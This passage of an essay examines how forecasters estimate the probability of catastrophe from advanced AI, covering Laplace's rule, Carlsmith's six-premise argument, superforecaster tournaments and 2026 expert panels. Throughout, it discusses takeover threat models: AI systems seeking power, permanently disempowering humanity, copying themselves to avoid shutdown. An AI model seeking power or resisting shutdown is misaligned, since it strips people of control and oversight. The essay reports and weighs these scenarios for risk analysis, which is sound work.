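The two answers for next year differ by a factor of about 3,600, though both rows are based on the same knowledge. When s is zero, the rule's answer depends mostly on how far back the user chooses to start counting. Starting in 1945 treats all earlier survival as irrelevant, while starting with the first humans assumes that a year with only stone tools tests survival as well as a year with hydrogen bombs. Neither count includes any years with advanced AI. If only such years matter, n is 0 and the rule gives 1/2.

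The zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody could ever be around to record a one.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, show that Laplace's rule gives different answers depending on the length of a trial. After ten years without an earthquake, a seismologist who treats the decade as one trial gets a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade, while one who treats each year as a trial gets 11/21, or about 52%. Sevilla and Erdil's corrected formula gives the same answer in any unit of time, but the user still has to choose when the count begins. They also warn that the formula does badly when an event probably takes a long time to occur and the record is short.

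Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) offers a better repair. Davidson was forecasting when AI would match humans at virtually any cognitive task, and Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance by 2036. He objected that the rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the first trial, here the first year of AI research. So he looked at reference classes, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and settled on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Starting from 1 in 300 lowered the forecast from 20% to 4%. That forecast is now old, but the method works for other questions. If the chance of technology causing extinction was 1 in 1,000 in the first year after 1945, then 81 years of survival would lower the annual chance to 1 in 1,081. This result depends almost entirely on the initial 1 in 1,000, so whoever chose that number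 has to defend it.

### The principle of indifference

Laplace's 1/2 comes from an older idea, the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability when no evidence favours any of them. People sometimes apply it directly to AI, arguing that we can't predict what will happen once machines are smarter than we are, so the chance of survival must be 50%.

Giving extinction and survival equal probability works only if they are the right possibilities to list. Dividing the probability equally among the four classes of outcome gives extinction 1/4, and adding "no advanced AI by the deadline" as a fifth lowers that to 1/5. Treating every number of survivors from zero to eight billion as equally likely makes the chance that nobody survives about 1 in 8 billion.

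A person who knows nothing could use any of these lists, but nobody can coherently accept more than one of the answers. The principle works for a die because its faces are physically alike, which is a good reason to treat them as equally likely. Extinction and survival aren't alike in that way. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed that the problem isn't limited to vague questions. He asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it, and got 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4 depending on what he treated as equally likely.

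Someone who says "50%, because I have no idea" is making a much stronger claim than it sounds, namely that extinction is as likely as not. A person with no idea has no grounds for that claim and would do better to give a wide range.

### Is survival the default, or catastrophe?

Many people arguing about AI skip the search for a base rate and treat one side as the default. Sceptics often say that the burden of proof lies with whoever predicts catastrophe. That rule makes sense in court, where it settles what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. But an acquittal doesn't mean that the defendant is probably innocent, and a forecaster has to say how probable extinction is. Someone who puts it at 0.1% is making a claim about the world, just like someone who puts it at 30%.

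The sceptic is assuming that the probability is tiny until someone shows otherwise. Freitas-Groff mentions one argument for this, that we should treat the risk from AI as lower than the risk from asteroids because it is harder to demonstrate empirically. This would follow only if dangers tended to be smaller when nobody could measure them. Astronomers can measure the asteroid risk partly because past impacts left craters, while a new technology has no record, good or bad.

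The better argument for scepticism is that people have predicted doom many times and been wrong. These false alarms are a reference class that should lower the starting number, by an amount that depends on how many there were. With Freitas-Groff's formula, 7 false alarms give about 6% and 81 give about 0.6%, and it would take about 500 to reach 0.1%. He thinks the formula probably overstates the risk, since it ignores humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years. Even so, the record of false alarms supports a low number much better than a negligible one.

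A commenter on *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* makes the opposite claim, that "the default outcome of AGI is doom". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI as capable as humans in every field.) The usual reasoning is that an AI could have any of a vast number of goals, few of which would allow people to survive. For example, the commenter suggests that a superintelligent AI might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop its machinery corroding.

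This assumes that the AI would be too powerful for anyone to stop, and that developers have so little influence over its goals that we can learn something about the likely ones by counting the possible ones. The second assumption applies the principle of indifference to goals instead of outcomes. Most possible arrangements of aircraft parts wouldn't fly, but real aircraft do because engineers don't assemble them at random. People who expect catastrophe can reply that engineers learned from crashes, and that AI developers can't yet read a system's goals or set them directly. That's a serious reply, but they have to argue for it step by step rather than just call doom the default.

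"Default" can also mean what would happen if nobody tried to prevent it. Someone who accepts Christiano's estimates of a 15% chance of takeover by AI that humans build, and 50% if nobody tried to avoid it, could call takeover the default in this sense and still expect it not to happen.

### What a base rate can still do

Critics call this kind of dispute reference-class tennis, because when one side cites mammoths, the other can always cite asteroids. Some go further and say that advanced AI belongs to no reference class at all. Freitas-Groff concedes that history is consistent with a wide range of probabilities, but replies that the exercise at least clarifies what each estimate is based on. Of his cases, only megafauna would by itself put the probability of extinction in the middle or high double digits. So someone who says 60% should be able to say whether they are relying on that comparison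 or on arguments specific to AI.

The comparison can also give reasons to raise or lower the starting number. By Freitas-Groff's figures, humans wiped out 62% to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Someone who expects AI to overtake us within months has more reason to use the higher figures than someone who expects decades of gradual change. He also thinks the rate from the asteroid class is probably too low for AI, because an accident is unlikely to kill everyone but something pursuing a goal might. His final probabilities are higher than his priors.

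His range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is a reasonable place to start, provided that people treat it as a range and give reasons for where they end up. Moving from 4% to 40% changes the odds from 24 to 1 against to 3 to 2 against, a factor of 16, which takes strong evidence or a strong argument. Moving from 4% to 0.01% changes the odds by a factor of more than 400, so it takes much stronger evidence or a much stronger argument, even though 0.01% sounds more cautious.

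## Breaking the question into steps

Moving far from a base rate requires arguments specific to AI. Forecasters usually turn such an argument into a number by decomposition, splitting a question into smaller ones and combining their probabilities. For example, a traveller who needs two trains to run on time might give the first an 80% chance of being on time, and the second a 90% chance if the first is on time. The chance that both run on time is then 0.80 × 0.90, or 72%. The second probability has to assume that the first train is on time, because snow that delays one train will probably delay the other.

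### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known decomposition of AI risk comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable AI with the wrong goals would have a reason to take power from people. He focuses on what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or military strategy. These systems also make plans and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans.

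He asks whether such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defines this as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, which roughly covers both extinction and lasting catastrophe.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if all earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
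| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

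The third and fifth premises lower the overall probability most. On the third, Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build an AI that would never seek power in any situation, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it encounters, and he thinks ordinary testing would reveal many problems before release. On the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less severe than humans losing control. Still, he thinks a world that had allowed that much damage would be in serious trouble.

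In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the premises. He encourages readers who disagree about when APS systems will be possible to substitute their own probability for the first premise. Someone who now puts it at 95% and accepts his other figures gets a total of about 7.5%. Even 100% would give only 7.9%, so his revision probably reflects more worry about the later steps too.

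### What other people made of the same premises

Open Philanthropy paid for outside reviews, which Carlsmith gathered in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The reviewers' overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of MIRI.

The forecasting company Good Judgment also asked 21 superforecasters about the premises. Superforecasters are people who have ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions. Carlsmith reports their median answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table shows these medians alongside his own answers and those of two reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner.

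| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 80% | 77% | 25% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder | 40% | 58% | 75% | 40% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 65% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 95% | 20% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 50% |
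| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.5% |
| Overall figure given | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.5% |

The superforecasters' estimates make Carlsmith's first three premises together twice as likely as his own estimates do, but the last three about 49 times less likely. The forecasters mostly doubt that the damage would become uncontrollable, so telling them that powerful AI is coming soon, or that it will be hard to make safe, probably wouldn't change their minds much.

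They also gave only 40% to the sixth premise. Carlsmith considers that premise largely a question of ethics and says he is less inclined to defer to them on it. Their 1% therefore isn't a neutral forecast, because it depends partly on how bad they think it would be for humans to lose power permanently.

Kokotajlo's overall figure is much higher than the product of his answers to the individual steps, and the same is true of the superforecasters. Kokotajlo's total may include catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. For the superforecasters, the product of the median answers needn't match the median overall forecast, because the person with the median answer to one question usually doesn't have the median answer to the next. In both cases, the answers to the individual steps may also be too low.

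### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, describes a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone lists many things that would all have to happen, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them and concludes that the outcome is very unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. One win can't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has survived five stages is stronger than people thought, so his chance at the sixth should be better than even.

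Small errors at each step also build up. Suppose an outcome requires six steps and each really has a 95% chance, so the outcome has a 74% chance. A cautious person who says 80% each time, because 95% sounds overconfident, ends up with 26%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that people tend to find moderate probabilities reasonable, so an argument like this can be convincing even when it badly underestimates the outcome's probability.

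Carlsmith anticipates this objection and agrees that people may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. He also agrees that AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises holding. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive. He therefore treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

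But he doesn't think these problems are a reason to skip the steps. Some outcomes require many things to happen, and a forecaster who goes straight to the conclusion can easily forget that. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises and gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He admits this is only weak reassurance, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

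Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, so the fallacy must be in the numbers or in the claim that every step is necessary. The best protection is to picture the situation each question assumes before answering it. By the fifth premise, safe systems have turned out to be much harder to build than dangerous ones, companies have released dangerous ones anyway, and those systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. A forecaster who pictures today's governments and companies instead is not estimating the right conditional probability.

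### Which side has to get lucky?

Soares objects to the direction of the argument as well as its length. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted under his forum name, So8res (2022), he argues that almost every path leads to disaster and that survival is a small target. ("Disjunctive" means that any one of several routes is enough.) He says people often assume he thinks disaster is the small target. He puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI in our lifetimes above 90%.

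In his view, survival requires three things. The world has to give at least one careful organisation enough time to make its AI safe. Researchers have to find every lethal problem early enough to solve it, mostly without a finished system to study. The organisation has to tell real solutions from fake ones under intense pressure, without leaking the technology or splitting into rival groups. He leaves out deliberate misuse, which he considers a more manageable risk.

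The same objection applies here in reverse, because a long enough list of requirements will make survival look hopeless. Soares accepts that the requirements are correlated and that some can substitute for others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. For instance, a brilliant technical solution might make good teamwork less important. But he thinks the requirements are correlated mainly because they all depend on how competent humanity is, and he takes the response to COVID-19 as evidence that we aren't competent enough. Adding more requirements to the list can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

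That answers the arithmetical objection, but a lot still depends on what he left off the list. An assumption can go unstated in a list of what survival requires as easily as in a list of what disaster requires. One reader objected that Soares had treated it as nearly certain that an early rogue AI would defeat us, without stating this as a premise. Carlsmith's fifth premise concerns much the same question, and the superforecasters gave that premise 5%.

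The forecaster Eli Lifland raised a milder version of Soares's complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He would rather ask how humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely than how it avoids catastrophe, because the world could get through 2070 without a catastrophe and still not have reached that state. He suspects that Carlsmith's framing leads people to give low estimates of the risk.

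The probability people give for catastrophe can depend heavily on whether they break catastrophe or survival into steps. Suppose someone tends to say 70% whenever a step seems more likely than not. When asked about catastrophe, she decides it requires three things: AI far more capable than people, goals that conflict with ours, and a failure to stop it. She gives each 70%, so catastrophe gets 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. When later asked about survival, she decides researchers must find a way to make AI safe, companies must use it, and governments must stop anyone who won't. She gives each of these 70% too, so survival gets 34% and catastrophe gets 66%.

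Her two lists can't both be right, since catastrophe and survival together come to only 69%. The other 31% belongs to futures that fit neither list. In one such future, nobody finds a way to make AI safe, but it never becomes powerful enough for that to matter. At least one of her lists must therefore include something that isn't necessary. The chance of catastrophe is 34% if all these futures turn out well and 66% if they all turn out badly. She needs to think about these futures directly, because multiplying either list more carefully won't help.

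Done properly, estimating the chance of catastrophe and estimating the chance of avoiding it give consistent answers. Carlsmith also rewrote his three premises as ways of avoiding catastrophe. He gives a 35% chance that APS systems won't be possible by 2070. If they are possible, he gives a 65% chance that safe ones won't be much harder to build, which adds 0.65 × 0.65, or 42%. If safe ones are much harder to build, he still gives an 80% chance that APS systems don't cause a catastrophe, which adds 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80, or 18%. Any one of these is enough to avoid catastrophe, and they don't overlap, so he can add them to get about 95%.

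Even if Soares and Carlsmith settled the question of framing, they would still disagree about what AI could do. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gives Carlsmith's three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a product of 77%, about 17 times Carlsmith's. Most of the gap comes from the last two premises, on whether safe systems will be much harder to build and whether unsafe ones would then cause a catastrophe. Soares thinks that an AI that reasons well enough could find a decisive weapon such as lethal nanotechnology, while Carlsmith finds it harder to tell a convincing story of sudden takeover without nanotechnology, biotechnology or unlimited hacking.

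### When the steps move together

People are often unsure what probability to give a step. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The average for each step is 0.5. If the two values are independent, there are four equally likely combinations, with products of 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. Their average is 0.25, the same as multiplying the two average probabilities, 0.5 × 0.5.

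Now suppose both probabilities depend on the same thing, such as how competent governments are. Either both are 0.1 or both are 0.9, so the product is either 0.01 or 0.81, and the average is 0.41. With six steps instead of two, the average would be under 2% if the probabilities were independent and 27% if they were all 0.1 or all 0.9.

Good conditional probabilities allow for this. The first step has a probability of 0.5. If it goes wrong, that is evidence that governments are incompetent, and the chance that we are in the 0.9 world rises from 50% to 90%. The second step then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, so the probability that both go wrong is 0.5 × 0.82, which is again 0.41. A forecaster who keeps the second step at 0.5 is ignoring the evidence from the first.

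### Froolow's simulation

In 2022 a health economist who posts online as Froolow argued that people had overestimated AI risk by neglecting uncertainty of this kind. He was entering a competition run by the philanthropic Future Fund. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if AGI was invented, and said that lowering this to 3% would be a major change of view. Froolow adapted Carlsmith's steps to the fund's question by assuming that someone invents AGI, dropping the 2070 deadline, and counting only catastrophes from an out-of-control AI. He then surveyed 42 readers of forums where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert.

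Multiplying the average answers to each question gave 18.7%. Froolow then had a computer build 5,000 artificial forecasts, picking a person at random for each question and using their answer. He took the method from a 2018 paper on why we see no sign of aliens. About half of these forecasts were below 3%, and around one in 20 were 50% or higher. He summarised them with a single figure of 1.6%.

The low forecasts come from multiplying the answers together. A single answer of 1% reduces the product to 1% or less, and no other answer can raise it again, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Optimistic and pessimistic errors therefore may not cancel out.

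The 1.6% is the geometric average of the odds in the 5,000 forecasts, and their ordinary average is 9.65%. Several readers argued for the ordinary average, for the same reason that it suits reference classes when one of them is right but nobody knows which. One reader noted that Froolow's results gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk exceeds 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the ordinary average, which is more than 1.6%.

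Froolow replied that the geometric average is a common choice for combining different people's forecasts, and that he cared more about the spread than about any average. He conceded he wasn't sure there was a principled reason to prefer one average here. For someone who wants a probability to act on, the readers were right. Suppose a bet wins you $80 if an event happens and costs you $20 if it doesn't, and the chance of the event is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The ordinary average is 25%, so taking the bet gains you $5 on average. If you used the geometric average, which is about 9%, you would wrongly refuse the bet.

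Mixing the answers also broke the links between them. Imagine that one person gives 10% at all six steps and another gives 99%. Their own totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%, but picking each answer at random from either of them gives an average of under 3%. In Froolow's data the effect was smaller but still large:

| How he combined the answers | Ordinary average | Geometric average of odds |
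|---|---|---|
| Mixed between respondents | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

So the same survey supports estimates from about 2% to about 17%, depending on two technical choices that most headline readers would never hear about. Keeping each person's answers together makes sense if people answer consistently high or low because of a view about some common cause, such as human competence. There is a better case for mixing answers from different people if the consistency comes from a gloomy or cheerful temperament. Froolow's correlations were modest, and he thought losing roughly half the value was tolerable when the uncertainty spanned factors of ten. His result also depended on a few very low answers. When he removed the most extreme ones at a reader's suggestion, the geometric average rose to about 7%.

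He was right that the spread can matter for decisions. He compared the problem to buying a house where the chance of a fire is 50% a year if a bad electrician did the wiring and 1% if somebody else did. The average is enough to price the insurance, but the owner would do much better to find out who did the wiring.

### Three personal attempts

Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, called her account of how to estimate the risk a "guide to guessing". The phrase fits decomposition, which replaces one large guess with several smaller ones. The smaller guesses are easier for others to challenge, but they are still guesses, and so is the choice of steps.

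Another forum author started with 37.5%, based on his inside view (his own assessment of the arguments), then applied a series of discount factors to reach 3.38%. A year later his figure was 17.42%. The first set of discounts had cut his estimate by a factor of 11, so most of the judgement was in the discounts. Three factors of 0.45 would do that, and none would look drastic. Discounts can also easily overlap. Someone who marks down an argument because his friends all believe it, and again because clever arguments are often wrong, may be counting much the same doubt twice.

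Multiplying by a discount also assumes that the risk is zero if the argument fails. Suppose someone has 9% confidence in an argument that implies a 37.5% risk, and would otherwise use a base rate of 4%. The overall probability is 0.09 × 37.5% + 0.91 × 4%, or about 7%, which is about twice the 3.4% from the discount alone.

The estimates of 3.38% and 17.42% can't be as precise as their decimals suggest, given that one is five times the other. The author may have had good reasons to change his mind, but "about 3%" and "about 17%" would have been just as informative. Carlsmith is more open about his uncertainty, reporting that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about, and that plausible low and high inputs gave totals from about 1% to 40%.

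Scott Alexander's 2026 list of his opinions on AI avoids some of this false precision by defining the gaps it deals with and giving quartiles. For example, a forecaster might give quartiles of one, three and ten years for the time between two defined milestones. That means a 25% chance of less than a year, an even chance of less than three, and a 25% chance of more than ten. Readers can then see both what the forecaster expects and how unsure he is. He still has to explain in words why he chose ten years for the upper quartile rather than twenty.

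## What other people's forecasts add

Geoffrey Hinton's own impression is that the risk from AI is above 50%, but other people he knows put it lower, and after allowing for their opinions he says 10% to 20%. In a recent BBC interview that Harford quotes, he called 10% "not unreasonable".

Forecasters call the first figure an independent impression, which is what a person believes from the arguments and evidence they have examined themselves. The second is an all-things-considered view, which also takes account of what other people believe and how far to trust them. The two can differ without inconsistency. A radiologist may think a scan shows a tumour, then learn that three equally good colleagues saw nothing. It still looks like a tumour to her, but she should now be less confident that it is one.

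The all-things-considered view is the one to act on, but the independent impression is usually more useful to other people. Suppose three researchers have independent impressions of 1%, 10% and 50%. If each of them averages all three before speaking to a journalist, they will all say about 20%. The journalist will report that experts agree on this number, though none of them reached it by their own reasoning. People who publish p(doom) figures rarely state which kind they are giving. Hinton could appear on a list as a moderate or a pessimist, depending on which of his two figures the compiler had heard.

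How much other people's views should change yours depends on whether they know things you don't and how well they reason about such questions.

### The 2022 tournament

Few people have both a superforecaster's record and an expert's knowledge of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to forecast better, brought superforecasters and experts together from June to October 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other risks first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. They could revise their forecasts at each stage.

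The Forecasting Research Institute couldn't pay participants for being right about extinction in 2100, so it paid them for writing persuasive reasons and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of disaster from every source. This supports the lower figures only if people who are better at predicting other forecasters also tend to be better at predicting the world, which nobody has shown for events so far away.

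| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction, counted as fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When they assumed that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070, their median for extinction more than quadrupled, to 1%. That is still well below the 3% the experts gave without assuming any arrival date, so doubts about whether AI will become powerful can explain only part of the gap.

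Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Their own accounts suggest practical reasons for this, though weak arguments on both sides could also explain it. They had 59 questions to cover, and mostly argued in comment threads with teammates they knew only by username. One remembered waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Forecasting also closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so most participants made their forecasts before they had talked to a capable AI system.

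### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and a single topic. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The sceptical group contained nine superforecasters and two experts, and the concerned group contained eleven experts. The institute found the concerned experts through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

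The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that even these small changes were unrelated to the arguments they had heard.

Apart from extinction, the definition of catastrophe covered only a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. Because this was so strict, the institute also asked for the probability that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. The groups were closer on this wider outcome when measured by ratio, but further apart in percentage points. The ratio between their figures fell from about 170 to 32, while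 the gap grew from 20 points to 31.

The two groups were much closer on a third question, which asked about extinction, large falls in population or very low well-being over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. Most of the remaining disagreement was about timing. The median year in which participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

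Surprisingly, this wasn't because the sceptics doubted that AI would become capable. They gave a 90% chance that by 2100 it would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking, and the concerned group gave 88%. The groups differed over what would follow:

- how long AI would then take to become far more capable than people at everything
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction
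- whether killing every human would still be hard for an advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the top cruxes would on average close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. The small effect may be unsurprising, since people who knew of a question that would settle their disagreement would probably disagree less to begin with.

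These disagreements rested on different ideas about what normally happens. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started by comparing advanced AI to the arrival of a more intelligent species, the comparison Freitas-Groff gave the most weight. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the results suggested that this followed from their position, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain what will cause it, whereas a sceptic can point to history. Another accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. He thought that if such an argument fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records, that is strong evidence against it.

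The second reader has a point, but the superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that resolved within two years. They know how often a surprising story about next year turns out to be false, which is useful but may tell them less about a technology that has never existed. Their summary of the concerned group's case also left out the point the group had put first, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

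*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) surveyed a wider group of 111 AI experts. They fell roughly into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the technical name for the idea that Carlsmith's argument starts from, and the least worried experts knew the least about such concepts. Reading more would not necessarily make them worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration hardly changed their minds after 80 hours of reading about it.

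### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the institute asked about disasters of very different sizes. The table gives the experts' median answers from its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Event | AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
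| AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | No assumption | not given | 62% | not given |
| AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Slow progress means that AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, while rapid progress means it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table doesn't give an overall probability for the larger catastrophe, so readers have to estimate the chance of each scenario themselves. Someone who gives 40% to rapid progress and 60% to slow progress, ignoring anything in between, gets 0.40 × 10% + 0.60 × 2%, or about 5%, by 2100.

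For 2050, the probability is 62% for the smaller event and between 1% and 5% for the larger. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before a larger one happened. If they are right, a deadly AI accident in 2030 should make people less worried about extinction, although it would also show that AI was more dangerous than the optimists had thought.

The superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% probability, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the general public, so they were not simply more optimistic than everyone else.

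None of these questions covers extinction, but ratios from the tournament allow a rough estimate. AI experts' median probability of extinction there was about a quarter of their median probability of catastrophe (3% and 12%), and superforecasters' was about 18% of theirs. If the same ratios held here, a 10% chance of catastrophe would imply about a 2% chance of extinction. The ratio between two medians may differ from the ratio in a typical forecaster's own answers, and these ratios are four years old, so the estimate is only precise enough to distinguish 2% from 10%.

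The AI experts in the tournament gave a 12% chance of the same catastrophe by 2100 without assuming rapid progress. The 2026 panel gave a lower chance even when assuming rapid progress. It is more likely that the institute recruited different people than that four years of rapid progress in AI reassured the experts. About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters.

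If AI progress is rapid, the panel's median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Many people would consider that a mixed outcome or worse, but a p(doom) that counts only deaths would leave it out.

### Forecasts of the benefits

Forecasters rarely ask about good outcomes, but the panel was asked about them in its tenth wave, in June and July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the following median forecasts from the panel's experts.

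| Measure | Recent level | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, in 2100 | 79 | 85 | 95 |

If AI progressed rapidly, respondents also expected rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. They expected growth in developing economies to stay close to 6%, and some feared that robots would take the factory jobs through which poor countries have usually become richer.

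In a worldwide Gallup poll, people rate their lives at 5.44 out of 10 on average. Most of the panel's median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 or 5.6, however fast AI progresses. Respondents noted that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had changed this average much. The average may therefore be a poor measure of how good a future is, or health and money may matter less to people than economists assume. Anyone who counts an outcome as good only if people are much better off has to decide whether 16 extra years of life would be enough if life satisfaction stayed the same.

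These forecasts are of quantities, so they don't give the probability of a good outcome. A median forecast of 95 for life expectancy is compatible with a 10% chance of catastrophe, because the median doesn't depend on how bad the worst tenth of outcomes is. So both waves could be right about the same rapid-progress world.

### Why the MIT figures look so much higher

In June 2026, Saeri, Graham and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland published *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, whose estimates looked far more alarming. It reports a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic result by late 2030 if governments and organisations took no further steps against AI risks. The highest figure was the 21.5%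 for dangerous capabilities that appears in Scribner's chart. By comparison, the expert panel's highest figure for a catastrophe by 2030 was 1%.

Most of this difference comes from the meaning of "catastrophic". In the Delphi study it meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The panel's larger catastrophe would kill over 800 million people. The Delphi experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe. That would be very hard to believe if a catastrophe had to kill a million people, but it is much easier to believe when the collapse of democracy also counts.

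The panel's smaller event, defined as 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, is a better comparison. The median expert gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it did happen, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying these gives a chance of roughly 16% by 2031. The definitions still differ in several ways, but 16% and 21.5% seem fairly close.

Using means also raises the Delphi figures. Saeri and colleagues published means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the panel's figures are medians. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the mean answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was about three times the median.

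The form of the question may also have affected the answers. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, says each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert with no idea might have unknowingly applied the principle of indifference and given each level 20 points, which implies a 20% chance of catastrophe. The figures don't show how many experts did this, but a question's format can have a large effect. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public about extinction, the median answer was 5% in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another, which used odds and different examples.

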